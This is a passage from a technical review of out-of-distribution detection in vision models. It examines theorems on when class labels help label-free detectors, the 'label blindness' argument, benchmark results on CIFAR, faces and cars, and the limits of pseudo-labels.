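| Ragdoll, outdoors | (0.50, −0.39) | (0.50, 0.39) |
| Sphynx, indoors | (0.50, 0.39) | (0.50, −0.39) |
| Sphynx, outdoors | (0.50, −0.39) | (0.50, −0.39) |
| Scottish Fold, indoors (OOD) | (0.50, 0.39) | (0.50, 0) |
| Dog (OOD) | (0.10, 0) | (0.10, 0) |

Without labels, the Scottish Fold has exactly the same embedding as the indoor cats, so no score could detect it. With labels, it lies 0.39 from the nearest cat. The dog lies 0.56 from the nearest cat either way, so labels don't make it easier to detect. Yang and colleagues' theorem on "label blindness" covers the extreme case, where label-free training learns nothing about the classes.

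### The two theorems

The theorems measure detection with a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on the embeddings to tell ID from OOD points. $\mathcal{G}$ is the amount by which labels reduce an upper bound on the probe's error. There are $N$ ID and $M$ OOD points. $A$ now stands for the links among ID points without labels, and $B$ for the links from OOD to ID points without labels. For each ID point, $q_i$ gives the average probability that an image of class $i$ produces it, and $p_i$ does the same for OOD points. Theorem 1 states that

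$$\mathcal{G} \ge \frac{C\phi_l}{N+M}\,\epsilon,$$

with a positive constant $C$ and

$$\begin{aligned}
\epsilon = {} & 2\sum_i \operatorname{Tr}\big(p_i q_i^\top B^\top\big) + \big(1 - \lVert B\rVert_F^2 \lVert A\rVert_F^2\big)\sum_i \lVert q_i\rVert_2^2 \\
& + r^2\Big(\lVert B\rVert_F^2\lVert A\rVert_F^2\,\frac{2(\tau-k)}{\tau-1} - 2\Big)\sum_i \lVert q_i\rVert_1 .
\end{aligned}$$

Here $r$ is the length of the longest ID embedding, and the $k$-th eigenvalue of $A$ is at least $\tau$ times the next one. If $\tau > k$ and there are enough points, Theorem 2 gives a simpler bound:

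$$\epsilon \ge \Big[1 + \lVert B\rVert_F^2\,\big(2N^2 - \lVert A\rVert_F^2\big)\Big]\sum_i \lVert q_i\rVert_2^2 .$$

Du and colleagues conclude that labels help most under three conditions:

- The OOD data lie close to the ID data, which makes $B$ large.
- The ID points have sparse connections without labels, which makes $A$ small.
- ID points have strong links to labelled data from other classes, which makes the $q_i$ large.

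The formula supports the last two conditions less well than the first. The entries of $q_i$ include a point's links to its own class, and these links contribute most of $\lVert q_i\rVert_2^2$. In a simulated graph from the paper, with three classes of 40 points each, the links average 0.7 to 0.8 within classes and 0.1 between them. Links within classes then make up about 97% of the sum of the $\lVert q_i\rVert_2^2$.

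The sparseness of the ID links barely affects the bound, because the formula subtracts $\lVert A\rVert_F^2$, which is about 1.4 in that graph, from $2N^2 = 28{,}800$. When Du and colleagues weakened the links within classes, the benefit of labels rose from 0.09 to 0.14, as they had predicted. But the same change lowered the $q_i$, so the right-hand side of Theorem 2 fell by about a quarter. This is consistent with the theorem, since a lower bound can fall while the true value rises, but it means the bound doesn't explain the rise.

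### How much the proof supports

The proof calculates the effect of a very small label weight and extrapolates it linearly. One of its two assumptions about the graph is the eigenvalue gap $\tau > k$. Du and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-100 and found $\tau$ to be about 8,800, while $k$ is at most 512.

The other assumption concerns the $q_i$, and the paper doesn't report checking it. Each $q_i$ must be a combination of the leading eigenvectors and must stay the same when each component is divided by its eigenvalue, which is possible only if all the eigenvalues involved equal 1. In a connected graph whose points have equal total weights, as the proof assumes, only the constant eigenvector has eigenvalue 1. Every ID point would then have to be equally likely to come from a given class, which rules out the class structure that labels are supposed to reveal. The simulated graph violates this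 assumption, which Du and colleagues adopted from earlier work to simplify the algebra.

The step from Theorem 1 to Theorem 2 also replaces all the probabilities $T$ between ID points with a single number. As printed, Theorem 2 can't be a numerical guarantee. With the simulated graph's values, including $\lVert B\rVert_F = 60$, its right-hand side is about seven billion and the factor in front of $\epsilon$ is at least a third, but $\mathcal{G}$ can never exceed 2. The paper reports a bound of 0.07 for this graph, close to the measured benefit of 0.09, so that calculation must have used a different scaling.

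The claim about near OOD data therefore depends mostly on simulations and experiments. In the simulated graph, labels reduced the probe's error from 0.09 to 0 on near OOD data, while on far OOD data the error was 0 with or without them. Increasing $\lVert B\rVert_F$ in steps from 60 to 120 raised the benefit of labels from 0.09 to 0.61.

### Experiments on CIFAR-100

Du and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 for 200 passes with each version of the loss, then evaluated the embeddings in three ways. They trained one probe on 75% of an OOD dataset and tested it on the rest. They trained a second probe on 300,000 random images and tested it on other OOD datasets. The third evaluation, a kNN score with $k=25$, used no OOD examples. The table shows AUROC in per cent, first without labels and then with them. The probe results are averages over three runs.

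| OOD data | Probe trained on the same OOD dataset | Probe trained on random images | kNN score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 100.0 → 100.0 | 77.1 → 83.0 | 93.9 → 86.3 |
| Textures | 99.8 → 99.9 | 70.9 → 75.2 | 61.7 → 81.1 |
| Places365 | 100.0 → 100.0 | 79.9 → 85.0 | 70.7 → 85.3 |
| LSUN, resized | 100.0 → 99.9 | 77.6 → 82.7 | 57.9 → 85.9 |
| LSUN, cropped | 99.2 → 99.4 | 83.4 → 89.5 | 75.5 → 83.2 |
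| CIFAR-10 (near OOD) | 85.9 → 89.0 | 55.4 → 67.7 | 58.6 → 74.3 |

The paper's headline result is that labels improved AUROC by 12.3% on near OOD data and 6.06% on far OOD data. These figures are percentage points and come from the probe trained on random images; the relative gains are 22% and 7%. The 6.06 is for cropped LSUN alone, which had the largest gain of the far OOD datasets. The average gain across those datasets is 5.3 points, so the difference between near and far is slightly larger than in the headline result.

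The probe trained on the same OOD dataset gives weaker evidence of the contrast, because it separated the far OOD datasets almost perfectly without labels, so adding them could barely improve the result.

Both probes also have an advantage over a deployed detector, because they learn from OOD examples. They show whether the embeddings contain information that could separate ID from OOD data, but not whether a label-free score would separate them. On SVHN, the same label-free embeddings gave 100.0% with one probe and 77.1% with the other. A linear probe can also fail where a distance score would work. In the cat example, the Scottish Fold lies halfway between the two breeds, so no straight line separates it from both, but its distance from the nearest cat would identify it as OOD.

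The kNN results are closer to real use, but they support the theory much less clearly. Labels raised the AUROC by 15.7 points on CIFAR-10 and by an average of 12.4 on the far OOD datasets. The gains on Textures and resized LSUN were larger than on CIFAR-10, but on SVHN labels lowered the AUROC by 7.5 points. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, labels added 9.0 points on CIFAR-100 and an average of 7.8 on the far OOD datasets. Labels therefore usually helped a detector without OOD examples, but the distance between OOD and ID data predicted the size of the gain poorly.

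Labels may help stronger detectors less. On CIFAR-10, the label-free embeddings with kNN scored 11 points lower than SSD with a larger network, and labels raised SSD's Mahalanobis score by only 2.5 points. ReSCOPED already scores 94.3% with a large frozen model, so labels could add at most 5.7 points. In terms of the graph, such a model probably already encodes most of the differences between classes that labels would otherwise add.

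Du and colleagues also tested the theorem's quantities on CIFAR-100. With SVHN as the OOD dataset, $\lVert B\rVert_F$ was 2,334 and the benefit of labels was 0.00. With CIFAR-10, they were 2,739 and 0.08. This fits the theory, but there were only two OOD datasets, and the probe's error on SVHN was already near zero. Between 40 and 240 training passes, $\lVert A\rVert_F$ fell by about a quarter while the benefit rose from 0.01 to 0.09. Longer training changes the embeddings in many other ways, so the fall in $\lVert A\rVert_F$ may not be the cause.

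### What the graph implies for pseudo-labels

Du and colleagues didn't test pseudo-labels, so the following is inferred from their graph. A pseudo-label adds edges between all the images in a cluster. True labels would add some of these edges too, but the others connect images from different classes. If 88% of a cluster's images come from one class, two randomly chosen members belong to the same class at most 79% of the time, so at least a fifth of the added edges are wrong.

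The harm from clustering errors probably depends on how they are spread across classes. Errors scattered over many classes add only a weak link to each. If a cluster merges two similar breeds in equal numbers, half of its edges connect one breed to the other, and training pulls the two together. An unfamiliar third breed then becomes harder to detect. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024), in *A noisy elephant in the room*, study whether OOD detectors are robust to wrong labels in the training data. Clustering errors may be more harmful than random labelling errors because they tend to involve similar classes.

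Clusters can also form around the wrong property. In the cat example, clustering the label-free embeddings would group the photographs by background. Adding 0.5 to the edges within these clusters, and halving all the weights as before, raises the background eigenvalue from 0.6 to 0.8 and lowers the breed eigenvalue from 0.2 to 0.1. The embedding still leaves out the breed, and the Scottish Fold lies only 0.11 from the indoor cats, compared with 0.39 with true labels. True labels helped by adding a distinction that the embeddings lacked, but clusters computed from those embeddings can only reinforce distinctions that the embeddings already contain.

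This suggests that pseudo-labels work best when the embeddings already separate the classes fairly well, and that they can't replace true labels where true labels would help most. The results of Cohen and colleagues are consistent with this, since SCAN's clusters improved detection far more than the less accurate k-means clusters did. SCAN's clusters also came from a separate network, which could have added distinctions that the pretrained network lacked.

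## When label-free detection fails: the analysis by Yang, Yu and Desell

In Du and colleagues' graph analysis, labels help more on some data than on others. Yang and colleagues identify a condition, which they call label blindness, under which a detector without labels must fail completely. If the features a network learns are statistically independent of the classes, no outlier score based on those features can recognise an unfamiliar class. They prove this for an idealised network and then test real detectors on classes missing from the training data.

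### Mutual information

Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For an embedding $z$ and a class $y$,

$$I(z;y) = H(y) - H(y \mid z).$$

The entropy $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the class before seeing the embedding, and $H(y \mid z)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If $y$ and $z$ are independent, their mutual information is zero.

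Suppose a dataset shows two people equally often, and each person smiles in half of their photographs and frowns in the other half. The expression then has an entropy of one bit. An embedding that records only who is in the photograph has zero bits of information about the expression. An embedding that indicates the right expression 90% of the time, for smiles and frowns alike, has 0.53 bits.

### The label blindness theorem

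In the theorem, each input has two independent parts, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The training task $y_1$ depends only on $x_1$, and the class $y_2$ depends only on $x_2$. In the example, the task could be recognising the person, while the classes are the expressions.

The network must keep all the information that its task requires. Among the embeddings that do so, training is assumed to find one that minimises

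$$L = I(x;z) - \beta\, I(z;y_1),$$

where $\beta$ sets the balance between a compact embedding and a useful one. This is the information bottleneck, a theoretical account of how networks learn. The theorem concludes that $I(x_2;z) = 0$, so the embedding has no information about the classes either.

The proof compares how much information the possible embeddings contain. All of them contain the $H(y_1)$ bits needed for the task, so the second term of the loss is the same for each. If the network always gives the same input the same embedding, the first term equals $H(z)$, which is at least $H(y_1)$ and equals it only if the embedding contains nothing beyond the answer to the task. That answer depends only on $x_1$, which is independent of $x_2$, so the embedding with the lowest loss contains no information about $x_2$. In the example, recording the person takes one bit. Recording the expression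 as well takes a second bit, which raises the loss without improving performance on the task.

Choosing the training images by class doesn't help. If the detector trains only on smiling faces, the two people still appear equally often, so training doesn't lead the network to encode expressions. A frowning photograph of either person then gets the same embedding as a smiling one. Any score therefore has the same distribution for ID and OOD images, and the AUROC is exactly 50%.

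### Why clustering can't restore the missing information

A clustering algorithm computes each image's cluster number $c$ from its embedding $z$. The data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, then guarantees that

$$I(c;y) \le I(z;y).$$

If the embedding records only the person, two clusters will separate the two people. Four clusters might also separate them by some other recorded detail, but neither clustering will separate smiles from frowns. Clustering can make class information easier to use, but it can't add information missing from the embedding. The same limit applies to prototypes and distances computed from the embedding.

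However, the inequality doesn't limit a second network that learns from the pseudo-labels, because that network also takes the photographs as input. Cohen and colleagues fine-tuned a network already trained on ImageNet's labels, so it could have encoded differences that SCAN's embeddings lacked. PALM instead learns its prototypes and embeddings together. The theorem would still apply to PALM if the network could match two copies of an image to the same prototypes without using anything related to the classes.

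### Partial information and Fano's inequality

Exact independence is an extreme case. For embeddings with a little class information, Yang and colleagues use Fano's inequality, which gives a minimum classification error $P_e$. Written for an embedding $z$ and $K$ classes, it is

$$H_b(P_e) + P_e \log_2(K-1) \ge H(y) - I(z;y),$$

where $H_b(P_e)$ is the entropy in bits of an event with probability $P_e$.

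With 100 equally common classes, $H(y)$ is 6.64 bits. If the embedding has 3 bits of information about the class, the left side must be at least 3.64. At an error rate of 40%, the left side is 0.97 + 2.65 = 3.62, which is slightly too low, so any classifier that uses this embedding must be wrong at least about 40% of the time. With zero bits, the minimum error is 99%, the same as guessing at random.

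This bound applies to classification, not to OOD detection. Suppose the 100 classes form ten groups of ten, and the embedding reveals only the group. It then has 3.3 bits of class information, and a classifier would be wrong 90% of the time. A detector using the same embedding could still do very well on far OOD data, because it could flag every input outside the ten groups, but it couldn't flag an unfamiliar class within one of the groups.

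### The adjacent OOD benchmark

The adjacent OOD benchmark withholds a random quarter of a dataset's classes, so a detector can't succeed merely by telling two datasets apart. Yang and colleagues repeat each experiment with three different splits.

They argue that nearly every real system faces this kind of input. They prove that a finite random sample can always miss a class, but the probability may be tiny. A sample of 1,000 images has a 37% chance of missing a class that makes up 0.1% of the population, and almost no chance of missing one that makes up 1%. The proof also doesn't show that a missing class will resemble the others. Their practical argument is stronger. Nobody can collect data from the future, so a dataset of diseases can't include a disease that doesn't exist yet.

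The three main datasets have classes that look alike:

- Faces has 28,709 training photographs with seven expressions, so each split withholds only one or two of them.
- Cars has 8,144 training images of 196 models, which often differ only in small details.
- Food has 101 dishes with 750 training images each, some of them mislabelled.

The labelled baseline was MSP on a ResNet-50. The label-free detectors included two ResNet-50s, one trained with SimCLR and the other to predict rotations. Yang and colleagues scored each with kNN and with SSD's distance from a single centre. They also tested a diffusion model that covers parts of an image in a checkerboard pattern and fills them in, making ten reconstructions per image. Large differences between the reconstructions and the original suggest an OOD input.

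The table shows mean AUROC in per cent. For the diffusion model, the two rows use different measures of the difference between images.

| Detector | Faces | Cars | Food | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled classifier, MSP | 70.8 | 69.2 | 78.8 | 85.3 | 78.3 |
| SimCLR, kNN | 52.0 | 52.5 | 61.1 | 77.6 | 68.8 |
| SimCLR, SSD score | 55.0 | 52.7 | 64.4 | 77.6 | 70.2 |
| Rotation prediction, kNN | 46.1 | 51.1 | 49.7 | 71.4 | 48.1 |
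| Rotation prediction, SSD score | 46.6 | 50.7 | 50.7 | 71.1 | 47.9 |
| Diffusion, perceptual difference | 54.7 | 53.8 | 52.9 | – | – |
| Diffusion, pixel difference | 55.3 | 51.6 | 52.5 | – | – |

Every label-free detector in the table performed close to chance on Faces and Cars. SimCLR with the SSD score trailed the labelled baseline by 14 to 17 points on the first three datasets and by about eight on the CIFAR datasets. Yang and colleagues attribute the smaller gap on CIFAR to its more distinct classes and to SimCLR learning more relevant features from it.

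The same kind of detector was nearly perfect on far OOD data. With Faces, Cars or Food as ID data and either CIFAR dataset as OOD data, SimCLR with kNN had an AUROC between 98.1% and 99.8%. Enlarging CIFAR images from 32 to 64 pixels blurs them, which may have made the task easier. Even so, the AUROC with Cars as ID data fell from above 98% on CIFAR to 52.5% on unfamiliar cars, as expected from the label blindness argument.

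Yang and colleagues also tested CLIPN, a zero-shot version of CLIP extended to recognise when a named class is absent. The table shows its AUROC with three scores.

| CLIPN score | Faces | Cars | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 58.7 | 76.5 | 80.5 |
| Competing to win | 47.0 | 65.0 | 70.9 |
| Agreeing to differ | 44.2 | 81.1 | 84.9 |

CLIPN's best score beat the labelled classifier's on Cars and Food, where captions use the class names much as the datasets do. On Faces, its best score was 12 points below the classifier's. The theorem doesn't cover CLIPN, because its pretraining used captions, but the Faces result shows that broad pretraining doesn't guarantee the features a particular task needs.

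### How well the experiments support the theorem

The theorem assumes that training discards everything irrelevant to the task, but SimCLR's loss has no term that penalises extra information. Telling 28,709 training faces apart takes about 15 bits. The network may get these from identity, pose and lighting, but expressions would also help. An embedding that identifies every training photograph also determines its expression, so the task and the classes aren't strictly independent within the training set. Detection, however, depends on whether the network also encodes the expressions of new faces.

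Yang and colleagues present one image-based sign that the SimCLR embeddings contained little class information. A heatmap of the parts of a face that influenced the network showed little response around features such as the eyebrows and mouth. But their results tables include no measurement of this information. They used a kNN classifier, presumably with class labels, to choose the best SimCLR embeddings during training. Reporting its accuracy would have tested label blindness more directly than AUROC does.

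Near-random detection alone doesn't show that the features lack useful information. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) studied features that describe how a network's embeddings change when parts of the network are switched off. In one test, the held-out class was a newsgroup about Mac hardware. Detectors that used no OOD examples had an AUROC between 51% and 60%, but a linear classifier trained on both ID and OOD examples reached 88.2% with the same kind of features. The networks had learned from class labels, so this isn't a test of SimCLR.

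A similar result comes from *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), a collection of 655 images from ImageNet's validation set that don't belong to any of its 1,000 classes. Every combination of eight networks and 21 detectors had an FPR95 of at least 51%, as did all eight zero-shot models. Giving one pretrained model the names of the OOD classes lowered its FPR95 to 6.0%. A real detector wouldn't have those names, but the result shows that the embeddings contained enough information to separate most of the images.

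The choice of image alterations may also explain part of SimCLR's failure. Yang and colleagues trained it to ignore cropping, colour changes and random rotation. Tack and colleagues had found that SimCLR was much worse at detecting outliers when trained to ignore quarter-turn rotations. Different alterations might have preserved more of the relevant features.

The labelled baseline was also weak. At the usual threshold, it wrongly accepted 88.2% of unfamiliar expressions and 88.8% of unfamiliar cars, compared with 95.1% and 93.7% for SimCLR with the SSD score. Labels improved the ranking of inputs considerably, but neither detector would be useful for rejecting these images. The detectors also differ in both training and score, so applying kNN to both networks would have isolated the effect of training with labels more clearly.

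### Is a held-out class a fair test?

Yang and colleagues describe adjacent OOD detection as a new task. However, *ICONIC-444* (2026) lists holding out some of a dataset's classes as an existing benchmark design, and Jin and colleagues had already tested their text detector on held-out intents. The newer contribution is to link this design to a theory of when label-free detectors fail.

Such tests are easy to get wrong. Balachandran describes a document benchmark in which memos were the OOD class but remained in the training data. The detector correctly treated them as familiar, and its AUROC was 32.6%. After he removed the memos and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 91.1%. Yang and colleagues avoid this error by withholding the OOD classes from training. The problem is harder to rule out with pretrained models, because their pretraining data may include similar images.

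*Testing the Test* (2026) raises a different objection, that the test is ill-posed when a held-out class overlaps the normal data in embedding space, because small differences can then make its images look either more or less normal than the ID images. This could explain why some AUROCs on Faces fell below 50%. But a hospital's detector will miss a new disease that overlaps known diseases in embedding space, whether or not such a case makes a good benchmark. The failure therefore still matters, even though high overlap is a reason to distrust small differences between detectors.

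### Can pseudo-labels replace true labels?

Yang and colleagues did not test detectors that train on pseudo-labels or learn prototypes, such as PALM and the method of Cohen and colleagues. In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection through the Lens of Model Generalization*, Garg and Wang defend pseudo-labels, arguing that a detector needs a consistent way of dividing up the training data, but that the divisions need not match the true classes.

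Their method trains a network without labels, groups its embeddings with k-means, and trains a classifier on the clusters. It scores each image by how strongly one of the classifier's layers responds, and the response tends to be stronger for familiar images. With 20 clusters on CIFAR-10, the mean AUROC was 95.4%, compared with 93.8% for the best of three networks trained on the true classes. With 200 clusters on CIFAR-100 it was 86.2%, and on ImageNet it was 90.4%. The ImageNet tests used other datasets as OOD data, so they don't test for label blindness.

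Garg and Wang also propose choosing the number of clusters by how well the classifier predicts the pseudo-labels of new ID images. This is useful because it requires no OOD examples, but only as a rough guide. On CIFAR-100, the gap between training and test accuracy was smallest with 100 clusters, which gave an AUROC of 85.7%, slightly below the 86.2% with 200. They also use kNN accuracy, which appears to require true labels, to compare ways of training the first network.

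They concede that true labels tend to work better, particularly on OOD data that resembles the training data. In one of their plots, the clusters divide CIFAR-10's birds into photographs of the whole body and photographs of the head, which may explain why. Learning this consistent distinction may help a network recognise that a house number is unfamiliar, but it doesn't teach the network to distinguish one species from another, which it would need to do to flag an unfamiliar bird.

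### Training with labels also loses information

The theorem applies to labelled training as well. A network trained to classify tissue samples doesn't need the information that they are tissue samples, because this is true of every training image. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Yu, Desell and two colleagues argue that such a network will discard this information and then fail on images from other domains.

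They tested this on 11 specialised datasets, withholding a random third of the classes and repeating each experiment with five splits. The table compares the kNN score on a frozen DINOv2 model with the same score on a ResNet-50 fine-tuned with labels. Each cell shows FPR95 on held-out classes, then on other domains.

| ID data | DINOv2, no ID labels (%) | ResNet-50, ID labels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue | 67.4 / 0.0 | 40.0 / 13.2 |
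| Satellite images | 69.1 / 0.3 | 48.4 / 31.3 |
| Food | 80.0 / 0.6 | 73.3 / 62.7 |
| Waste materials | 87.2 / 0.4 | 77.9 / 33.3 |
| Rocks | 91.9 / 6.6 | 77.3 / 61.8 |
| Kidney tissue | 89.3 / 0.0 | 92.6 / 31.6 |

The labelled network did better on held-out classes in five of the six datasets, and DINOv2 did much better on other domains in all six. The networks differ in architecture and pretraining, so labels may not explain the whole difference. But this comparison uses the same score for both networks, unlike the earlier comparison with MSP.

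The results also contradict the theorem's strict form. If labelled training removed all information about the domain, detection on other domains should be no better than guessing, but the labelled detectors had average AUROCs between 82% and 94% across the datasets other than Rocks. Real networks evidently keep much information that their training task doesn't require. The paper acknowledges that complete compression may not happen in practice and that its experiments don't measure mutual information directly.

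A detector can combine the two kinds of embedding. The paper's version first uses DINOv2 to reject images from other domains, with a threshold that accepts 99% of the training images. It then applies a labelled detector to the rest. For kNN on the ResNet-50, this reduced average FPR95 on other domains from 25.8% to 2.5%, but FPR95 on held-out classes, which are harder to detect, stayed at about 64%.

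### When label-free detection is acceptable, and what a few labels could add

Yang and colleagues rule out a single label-free method that works for every possible set of classes, but they consider label-free detection reasonable when missing an adjacent class would do no harm. For example, if a system only has to recognise that a patient has some disease, it doesn't matter whether it treats a new disease as a familiar one. They also consider it reasonable when adjacent classes are very unlikely, as with a complete collection of Second World War aircraft, to which nobody can add a new model. Label-free detection can also work when the training task depends on the same features as the classes.

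For other cases, they recommend research on methods that learn from one or a few labelled examples per class. They don't say how many labels the adjacent benchmark would require, and no one appears to have published an answer. PROWL, the road-scene detector, already works with 5 to 20 outlined objects per class, but its tests don't measure how well it separates similar classes.

The data-processing inequality suggests how to use a small number of labels. If the embedding contains no information about expressions, labelling a few hundred faces can't help a detector that leaves the embedding unchanged. The labels have to be used to change the network or choose a different one. If the information is present but the score uses it poorly, the detector can use the labels to find the directions in the embedding space that separate the classes and give them more weight.

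A developer could tell these cases apart by training a simple classifier on some labelled examples and testing it on the rest. Accuracy close to chance would suggest that the embedding lacks the necessary features, although a more flexible classifier might still find them. High accuracy would show that the embedding separates the known classes, but an unfamiliar class might differ from them in other ways. The developer could check this by withholding a few labelled classes in turn, as the adjacent benchmark does. That would require enough labels to find every training example of the withheld classes, since any left in the training set would repeat the error in the document benchmark.
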